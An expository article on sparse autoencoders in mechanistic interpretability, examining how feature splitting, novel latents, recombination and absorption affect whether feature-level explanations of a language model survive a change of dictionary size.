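# Whether explanations built from sparse-autoencoder features survive a change of dictionary size

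## Sparse autoencoders and the explanations built from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Many dictionary entries seem to match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and researchers use those entries to explain the network's behaviour. Researchers also choose the dictionary's length. A longer dictionary for the same network has different entries, so an explanation written with one dictionary may have no obvious translation into the other. Researchers disagree about whether such an explanation describes the network or only the dictionary.

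### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The list for one token at one point in the series is called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments, the vectors between layers have 768 numbers. Inside some layers, each number is the output of a single neuron, and the obvious way to interpret such a vector would be one neuron at a time.

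Explaining a model by interpreting its individual neurons often fails because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states it, a model encodes more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model itself represents. If there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so each has a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many mixtures.

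A small case shows how this can work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, and suppose one reads off a colour by taking the dot product of the vector with that colour's direction. If only red is present, at strength 1, red reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If red and blue are both present, each reads only 0.5, because each cancels half of the other. In general, the reading for feature $i$ is

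$$z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle a_i, a_j \rangle\, z_j ,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of the feature and $a_i$ its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small if few of them are present at once, which is why superposition suits properties that are rare in text.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of fully separate directions is enough to make each neuron respond to several properties. Bricken and colleagues describe another way, using an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, that never occur together and each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If the neuron is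 on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model represents more single-meaning features than it has neurons.

SAEs rest on a stronger assumption, which *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) separates into two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation vector $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions,

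$$x \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M .$$

Under the sparsity hypothesis, any one vector needs only a few of the weights, however large $M$ is. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its vector would be a sum of directions for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive victory and so on, but not cats or algebraic geometry. Sparsity also makes it possible in principle to recover the directions and their weights from the vector. When there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations add up to the same vector, but if the directions are suitably spread out, only one combination with few terms does.

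### Encoder, decoder and loss

Nobody knows the directions $a_i$ or how many there are. An SAE learns its own list of directions, whose length $m$ the researcher fixes in advance. A latent is an entry in this list together with the rule for when it is active. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which blurs the difference between these parts of the SAE and any features the model itself has.

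In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder computes how active each latent is,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and the decoder adds up the active latents' directions to give a reconstruction of the vector,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

For each latent the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative (this last step is the ReLU). The vector $d_i$, of length 1, is the latent's decoder direction: what the latent contributes to the reconstruction per unit of activity. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$ to make the following loss small on average over many activation vectors:

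$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x).$$

The squared distance favors accurate reconstructions. The L1 penalty favors descriptions with few and weak activations, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The decoder directions are held at a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

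The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, and most later types of SAE avoid this by controlling sparsity in other ways. Gated SAEs decide which latents are active separately from estimating how strongly they activate, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations on each input, while BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ per input across a batch.

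Suppose a dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), $b_d$ is zero, and the activation vector is (3.2, 3.9). If the encoder's sums for the three latents are −0.7, −2.5 and 5, the activations after the ReLU are 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (0.2, −0.1), which gives a squared error of 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.5 and the loss is 0.55. The other two latents could have reconstructed the vector exactly, with activations of 3.2 and 3.9, but the penalty would have raised the loss to 0.71. Training therefore favours using the single latent, despite its small error.

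If we remove the third direction from the dictionary, the best description of the vector uses two latents instead of one, although the vector is still (3.2, 3.9) and the model has not changed.

Three quantities recur whenever researchers compare dictionaries. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; it was 1 in the case above. The reconstruction error is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, here (0.2, −0.1). The fraction of variance unexplained, which *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses as its main measure, compares the error with the activations over a whole set of inputs:

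$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} .$$

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 if the SAE reconstructs the activations exactly and 1 if it does no better than outputting the average activation vector every time. Many papers report one minus this number, the fraction of variance explained.

### What the researcher chooses and what training decides

Before training an SAE, the researcher chooses a point in the model, a body of text to run through the model, a dictionary size, and a sparsity setting, which is $\lambda$ or $k$ depending on the type of SAE. Training then determines each latent's direction and when it is active, without using a list of concepts or changing the model's own weights. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is most active and proposes a description.

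SAEs vary widely in dictionary size and L0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used eight SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. Their L0 was between 35 and 44, so the largest used about one latent in 2,200 on a typical token. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each at L0 values of 80 and 160. These settings give four descriptions of the same activations, even with the text and the type of SAE held fixed. Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a neutral setting, but *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) disputes this.

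A sparse autoencoder's loss does not measure whether its latents match the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), notes that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering underlying structure. Researchers can check the match on artificial data, where they chose the true directions themselves. Because they don't know the true directions in a language model, they have to judge a latent by whether explanations built on it make correct predictions.

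### A feature-level account and its three claims

In an invented example, a language model continues the words "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" with "Celsius". A researcher trains an SAE with 4,000 latents and finds that latent 212 is active on the word "degrees". The researcher proposes that latent 212 stands for recipes in metric units, that it is active throughout such recipes and almost nowhere else, and that it makes "Celsius" more likely when active. This is a feature-level account, an explanation of a behaviour in terms of specific latents, each with a stated meaning and effect on the output.

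The account makes three claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The label "recipes in metric units" is a hypothesis about what latent 212 represents, and the examples that suggested it cannot test it. Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. A better test uses near misses, such as recipes in cups and ounces or metric text about carpentry. If latent 212 is active on the carpentry text, the label should have been "metric units".

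An explanation of when a latent is active can fail in two ways. The latent may be active on text that doesn't fit the explanation, or inactive on text that does. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a latent they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. In a sample of Arabic text, however, the latent was inactive on the prefix "al-", the definite article, and another latent was active in exactly those places.

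**What it does to the output.** To test this, a researcher edits the activation vector inside the model and lets the remaining layers run. The edit needs some care. Replacing $x$ with an altered reconstruction also throws away the reconstruction error, and the change in output then mixes two causes. Subtracting only the latent's own contribution,

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

leaves the error in place. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic latent, the model's predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse. An SAE trains on activations alone and has no access to the model's output, so a sensible effect on the output is a check that the training did not build in.

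Even a clean result has limits, because the edited vector may be one that never arises in normal operation, and the output may then change through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. A latent can also pass the other tests and have no effect in this one. For example, latent 212 might track metric recipes perfectly while "Celsius" depends on something else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a source of proposed features, each of which still needs semantic and causal tests.

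### A larger dictionary for the same model

Suppose the account of latent 212 passes all these tests. A second researcher then trains an SAE with 64,000 latents on the same layer of the same model, with the same text. The model's weights, activations and preference for "Celsius" are unchanged. Training starts afresh rather than adding 60,000 latents to the old dictionary, so the original latent 212 can't be looked up by its number. The second researcher has to search for a counterpart by comparing decoder directions or the inputs on which latents are active. In real dictionaries, such searches find latents that have split, lost some of their cases or recombined, and part of the activation remains in the reconstruction error at every size.

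A larger dictionary refines the account if a group of its latents can replace the old latent. Together, these latents must be active on about the same inputs as the old one, and removing them all must have about the same effect on the output. Suppose the new dictionary has one latent for metric baking recipes and another for metric recipes for meat and vegetables. Together they are active on the text where latent 212 was active, and removing both makes "Celsius" less likely, as removing latent 212 did. In this case, the first researcher's account was correct but coarse.

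An explanation does not survive a larger dictionary if no latent or group of latents in that dictionary plays the same part. Suppose the new dictionary has a latent that is active on "degrees" after any number between 100 and 250, whether in recipes, kiln manuals or chemistry notes. Removing it makes "Celsius" less likely. Other latents are active on "grams" and "flour", but removing them doesn't change the probability of "Celsius". No latent or group of latents among the 64,000 is active specifically on metric recipes and also has the old effect. The model now appears to have predicted "Celsius" from the number, since 180 is an ordinary oven temperature in Celsius and a very low one in Fahrenheit. Latent 212 had seemed responsible because its decoder direction pointed partly along the direction for such numbers, so subtracting it also removed some of that information.

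The first researcher's measurement still holds. Subtracting that vector from the model's activations makes "Celsius" less likely whichever dictionary the vector came from, because the effect is a fact about the model. But the explanation that the model writes "Celsius" because it represents the text as a metric recipe no longer holds.

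## What happens to features when the dictionary grows

Researchers who train dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of a model see four changes as the size increases. Some latents split into narrower ones. Some latents in the larger dictionary match nothing in the smaller one, and others combine properties that used to have separate latents. Some general latents also seem to fit their labels but are inactive on some of the inputs those labels cover, which is easier to miss than the other changes.

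### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues described the best-known split. Their model had one layer of 512 neurons, and they compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The smallest had a single latent for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and it seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary had three base64 latents, which together were active on about the same tokens, and the largest had many more.

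One of the three latents was active mostly on letters in base64 and another mostly on digits. Both made further base64 tokens more likely, but the digit latent raised the probability of digits much less, probably because two neighbouring digits form one token, so a token of digits rarely has another after it. Bricken and colleagues saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. Its top examples contained base64 that decodes to ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character code, while none of the top examples for the other two latents did.

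The researchers had not expected the model to distinguish encoded text from other base64, so they learned something about its activations from the split. Without the smaller dictionary, though, they might have been puzzled by a latent that seemed to represent base64 but was inactive on most of it.

When a latent splits, the new latents can also have different effects on the output. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which favoured general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The largest of the three had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", in abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup"), and in gravitation and field theory ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). If the SAE had divided the inputs at random, the new latents would have had about the same decoder directions and effects, so the activations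 must differ between these subjects. But they could differ gradually, and the boundaries might then fall elsewhere in a dictionary of another size.

A latent in a small dictionary can be close to the average of several latents in a larger one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents trained on GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 49,152 had latents for individual days, and the mean of their directions was close to the direction of the original weekday latent. Some latents also covered several days.

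From the splits they observed, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return "some idealized set of features", which they called the "true features". In a limited dictionary, each latent would cover a cluster of similar true features and be somewhat less specific than any of them. If so, finding the correct number of latents would matter less than it seems, because a small dictionary would be a usable summary of a large one. They also saw latents at one size both split and merge to form those at the next, so refinement did not follow a simple tree.

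The measured number of features can depend on the sparsity setting as well as on dictionary size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on a network of 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every size tried, and with a penalty of 10, the features disappeared. A count that levels off is therefore weak evidence for a true number of features unless it does so across a range of penalties.

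A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many of its latents are in use. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations. The widest dictionary split features further, but a much larger share of its latents were dead, meaning they never activated.

### Latents without a counterpart

If features only split as the dictionary grew, the larger dictionary would represent the same content as the smaller one in more detail. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test whether the larger dictionary also represents content that the smaller one misses.

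The basic step is to take one latent from the larger dictionary and add its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Researchers have tested latents from a larger dictionary by adding them to a smaller one and measuring the squared reconstruction error over many inputs. If the error goes down, the latent supplies something that the smaller dictionary had left out. If it goes up, the smaller dictionary had already reconstructed that part of the activation, and the combined dictionary counts it twice.

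Writing $e$ for the smaller dictionary's error on one input, the squared error after the insertion is

$$\|e - f_j d_j\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2 f_j\,(e \cdot d_j) + f_j^2 ,$$

which is lower than before only if $e \cdot d_j > f_j / 2$. In other words, more than half of what the latent would add has to be missing. The vector (3.2, 3.9) from the earlier example shows the opposite case. One latent reconstructed it as (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.05. A second copy of that latent would make the reconstruction (6, 8) and raise the squared error to 24.65.

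Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues instead compared decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. They called a latent novel if this value was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent if it was above. They chose 0.7 because it was roughly where inserting a latent changed from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it.

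A reconstruction latent from the larger dictionary has to replace latents in the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues swapped latents in groups. They linked latents across the two dictionaries when their cosine similarity was above 0.7, and treated all latents joined by a chain of links as one group. They then removed the group's latents from the smaller dictionary and inserted those from the larger one. For a split like the base64 one, this would mean replacing one latent with three.

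Adding novel latents raises L0 because more latents are active on each input. Swapping groups usually lowers it because fewer latents in the larger dictionary are active for similar content. The researchers alternated these two steps, adding first and then swapping, to move gradually from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. Most single swaps raised the error, but the swapping stages lowered it overall.

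Their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small had the following properties. The last column shows how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, where 1 is normal performance and 0 is performance with those activations set to zero.

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
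| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The reconstruction error fell by 58% while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Some of the early fall may come from the rise in L0, since a reconstruction with more active latents is usually more accurate. But from 6,144 latents upwards, L0 hardly changed and the error still fell by 30%. The reduction in error shrank from 18% for the first doubling to 6% for the last.

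Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary stood for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and for "protect" and "security" (0.30). On inputs with "make sure", error was higher than usual for both dictionaries, by 0.59 for the smaller and 0.29 for the larger.

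Bussmann and Leask inserted each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary, one at a time, into the dictionary of 768. Of the 657 latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary, 628 lowered the error. Adding all 657 together lowered it by almost 10%, about half of the improvement gained by going from 768 to 1,536 latents. Of the 879 latents with a close match, 598 raised the error but 281 lowered it, so nearly a third of the apparent duplicates also supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked.

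Training a new SAE changes some latents even if the size stays the same, so retraining could account for part of the difference. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size and found a match above 0.7 for 94% of latents. The remaining 6% is far below the 43% without a match in the move from 768 to 1,536.

The proportion of novel latents depends on the cut-off for cosine similarity, which Bussmann and Leask called somewhat arbitrary. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Leask and colleagues found that the effect of inserting a latent changed sign at a cosine of about 0.4, so they used that value instead. This makes the percentage of novel latents in GPT-2 hard to compare with the percentage in Gemma. The error measurements do not depend on the cut-off, so they are firmer evidence that many latents in the larger dictionaries carry information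 that the smaller ones lose.

### Recombination

In some of the groups that Leask and colleagues swapped, a latent in the larger dictionary had a high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller one, so it appeared to combine them rather than result from a split.

They give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine latents, one for each pairing, and describe any coloured shape with just one, but it would no longer have a latent for blue. Leask and colleagues found similar combinations when they used a second SAE to break down decoder directions. For example, it split an "Einstein" latent into parts for science, Germany and fame.

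Cosines are a crude way to detect such combinations. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off for GPT-2. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the rule would class it as novel even if it contained nothing new. The insertion test partly checks for this mistake. Adding a mixture of parts that the smaller dictionary already reconstructs well should raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised it, so plain recombinations can account for only a few of them.

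*Tree SAE* (2026) uses a measure that needs only one dictionary. It takes each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then averages these values. In the colour example with perpendicular directions, the six-latent dictionary scores 0. The nine-latent one scores 0.5, because "blue square" and "blue circle" share half of their content. But latents that split from a common one, such as those for base64 letters and digits, also tend to have similar directions, so a high score can result from either recombination or splitting.

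### Absorption

Most properties of text have no complete list of cases, so it is hard to find out which ones a latent misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, therefore studied the first letters of words, which anyone can label with certainty. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, followed by another word whose first letter the model had to supply. They ran the activation vector at that last word through the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public collection from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per dictionary and a range of L0 values.

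For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector to decide whether a property is present. Unlike an SAE, it learns from labelled examples. They then looked for the latent most similar to each probe. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes, so the letter information was in the activations even where no single latent tracked it fully. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. The letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer right words but were active on more wrong ones.

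One of the SAEs, at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, had a latent for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false detections and missed cases, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. But the latent was inactive on the word "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responded to "short" in its various spellings and capitalisations, was active on that word.

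The "short" latent's decoder direction contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. To test whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set each latent's activation to zero in turn and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct letter to the others. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent and repeated the test, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the S component. They called this feature absorption. The SAE's sparsity objective favours it because one active latent can then represent what would otherwise take two.

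The rest of their study measures how common absorption is. For each letter, they first assembled a group of latents that together detected it, adding a latent as long as it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Using a group keeps ordinary splitting from being counted as absorption. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for capital and small L, each of which would be expected to miss the other's words. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which every latent in the group was inactive. Such a word counted as a case of absorption if one latent's effect on the answer exceeded every other latent's by at least 1.0 on their scale and that latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

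The absorption rate was higher in the dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two other small open models.

Their rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out words on which the main latent is only weakly active and words for which several latents share the missing part. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer, so removing latents at the original word has little effect. However, the first letter is only one property, and each letter covers thousands of words. The rate could be quite different for a property with fewer common special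 cases.

### Absorption in later tests

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured absorption in a much larger set of SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They also revised the absorption score to cover all layers, partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature.

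On Gemma, absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type of SAE. It increased only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries require the first latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Reconstruction improved over the same range of sizes, as did automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a short description. A larger dictionary can therefore have latents that are easier to describe but have more exceptions. Training may confound these results, because every SAE was trained on the same amount of text and larger dictionaries may need more. The letter test also gave different results on Pythia, perhaps because such a small model is worse at spelling.

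*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average SAEBench absorption scores between 24% and 36% for its SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B. The spread around each average was about 20 percentage points, so differences of a few points between SAEs mean little.

It is less clear how far the SAEBench absorption score can be trusted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's measures and found two unfit for evaluating SAEs. The audit left out the absorption score because it detects one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. The case that absorption grows with dictionary size therefore rests mainly on the agreement between two ways of measuring it, both of which use first letters.

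Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied meaning rather than spelling and used "absorption" in a different sense. They asked whether the members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear in the fruit family, end up sharing one direction instead of having separate ones. This would be the reverse of the "short" case, where a specific latent absorbed the general property. In SAEs on Pythia-160m, they compared decoder directions with the direction of a family and with those of its members. The difference between the two comparisons followed the order their theory predicts, including in families they had not used to develop the measure (correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11). Randomly assembled families did not show the pattern. This is evidence that SAE dictionaries reflect such hierarchies, but it does not replicate the first-letter result, and the comparison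 did not vary dictionary size.

The models in all of these tests date from 2024 or earlier, even where the tests are from 2026.

### Damage to the three claims

An explanation built from features includes claims about what a feature means, when it is active and how it affects the output. A larger dictionary can undermine one of these claims without affecting the other two.

A split mainly affects the explanation's claim about what the latent means. The label "base64" was correct for the old latent but coarse, and it did not show that the model treats encoded text differently. The claim about activity still holds for the three new latents as a group, and the claim about the output may also hold.

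A latent that has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary can make the claim about the output wrong. In the dictionary of 768, the "suggest, note, report" latent has a cosine of 0.35 with the missing "make sure" direction, so subtracting it also removes some of whatever the model represents along that direction. A researcher with only the small dictionary would attribute the whole effect to "suggest". This is the same mistake as in the invented "Celsius" account, where the effect of a number was attributed to metric recipes.

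Recombination also weakens the same claim, but in a different way. In the coloured-shapes example, the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles together cover exactly the cases where the old "blue" latent was active. But removing them also removes the shape, so no group of latents in the larger dictionary has the same effect as the old one. An explanation that uses the "blue" latent would therefore not carry over, even though the model represents blue.

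Absorption first makes the claim about activity false for some words. A latent labeled "active on words that start with S" may be inactive on "short", and the examples used to write the label will not show this. The claim about the output then fails on the same words, because removing the latent has no effect where it is already inactive.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave for a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and it worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

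Karvonen and colleagues report a similar decline in a test that removed gender-linked latents from a classifier meant to recognise professions. For most types of SAE, the removal worked less well as the dictionary grew. But this test is one of the two that Chanin's audit rejected. At the test's usual setting, the scores of two out of four SAEs fell as training went on. The letter edits are therefore better evidence that changing a single latent becomes less reliable in a larger dictionary.

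## The view that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features

Splitting, recombination and absorption don't establish that a model lacks a fixed set of features for an SAE to find. Even if the set were fixed, a dictionary that is too short would produce all three, because it would have to merge some features and leave out others. A longer dictionary would then separate the merged features and add the missing ones, and latents that already matched a feature would stay as they were.

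Bricken and colleagues had a similar hope. They reasoned that if directions in activation space have meanings, a "basic set" of directions may combine to make the more complex ones. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 latents. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description, although similar features in different models suggested to them that features exist beyond any one model. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* drew the opposite lesson from the splits Bricken and colleagues had observed, arguing that SAEs may learn combinations of true features and miss other features entirely.

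At that point, researchers had no agreed definition of a true feature. Peng and colleagues propose one and call the features that meet it atomic, or atoms. They prove theorems about atoms and derive predictions about what happens as a dictionary grows.

### Exact sums of a few directions

Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model produces for an input $x$. The theory has a single postulate. There is a list of $M$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $A$, and for each input there are non-negative strengths $z(x)$, of which at most $K$ are above zero, such that

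$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \quad \text{for every input } x .$$

The sum must be exact, whereas the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis requires only an approximate match. $M$ is the number of atoms, and the description length $K$ is the largest number of atoms required for any input.

The directions must also allow someone who has only the vector to work out the strengths. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), an early source of the TopK design, gives the simplest failure, a dictionary in which two entries are identical. A vector along that direction could then come from either entry. Peng and colleagues exclude this and subtler failures with the lower restricted isometry property, which requires a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

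$$\|A v\|_2 \ge \gamma \|v\|_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

The inequality means that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. The limit is $2K$ because the argument compares two descriptions of the same vector. If $z$ and $z'$ each use at most $K$ directions, their difference uses at most $2K$. If both give the same vector, then $A(z - z') = 0$, so the inequality forces $z = z'$.

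The three colour directions at 120 degrees to each other satisfy this condition for $K = 1$ but not for $K = 2$. With $K = 1$, the condition covers pairs of colours. The worst case is two colours at equal strength, where $v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the sum of the two directions has length 1, so $\gamma$ is about 0.71. With $K = 2$, the condition covers all three directions at once, and it fails because they add up to zero. In thousands of dimensions, a random list of directions usually satisfies the condition, even if there are many more directions than dimensions.

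Trained SAEs may not meet this condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that whether they do is poorly understood, and adds that an SAE's encoder may be too simple to compute the right strengths even from the right directions. The theorems of Peng and colleagues do not address either problem, because they compare only dictionaries that meet the condition and allow any function, however complicated, to choose the strengths.

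### Why the atoms would be unique

A vector could have one exact description in each of several dictionaries. Theorem 1 rules out most of these alternatives if the strengths are "rich". Richness means that for any choice of $K$ atoms, some inputs use just those atoms, and the strengths on these inputs do not all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. For two atoms, the strengths are points in a plane, and they are not rich if they all lie on a few lines through the origin. This would happen if "England" were always exactly twice as strong as "tennis".

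In the coloured-shapes example from the discussion of recombination, if blue and square always have equal strength, both dictionaries describe a blue square exactly, but the nine-latent dictionary uses only one latent and the six-latent dictionary needs more. If the strengths vary independently, a single "blue square" direction cannot produce a vector with twice as much blue as square, so the nine-latent dictionary can no longer describe every input with one latent.

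A rival dictionary with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them active at once, might also reproduce every vector exactly. By Theorem 1, the rival is the atomic dictionary in a different order if it has the same size and description length, if $k < K$, or if $m < M$ and $k < 2K$. Reordering doesn't reduce $M$ or $K$, so no rival can meet either of the last two conditions. A dictionary with even one fewer entry than the atomic dictionary would therefore need at least $2K$ active entries for some input to reproduce every vector exactly.

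The proof links each atom to the entries of the rival dictionary that add up to its direction. If $k < 2K$, a counting argument based on Hall's marriage theorem assigns a different entry to every atom, so the rival has at least $M$ entries. A further theorem, which holds for almost every choice of atomic directions, gives a much higher price for a smaller dictionary:

$$k \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M - m}{M} ,$$

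where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is larger than $d$. With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer entries than there are atoms would need at least 309 of them for some input.

Richness is a severe requirement. When $K$ is 2 or more, no finite collection of texts can meet it, because one can draw a line from the origin through each of finitely many points. It also requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, including combinations that no writer would produce. It fails whenever one feature implies another. For example, no input about dogs can lack the feature "animal". Theorem 1 does not cover dictionaries that have more entries than there are atoms and use $K$ or more at once. Peng and colleagues remark that someone could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate.

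### Which atoms a short dictionary recovers

An SAE probably has fewer latents than the model has atoms, and its reconstructions are only approximate. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns this case. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, the share of inputs on which it is active, and number the atoms from the most to the least common. The tail mass

$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

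is the total prevalence of the atoms that would not fit into a dictionary of size $m$ if it held the commonest ones. Take any dictionary of size $m$ with at most $K$ active latents whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

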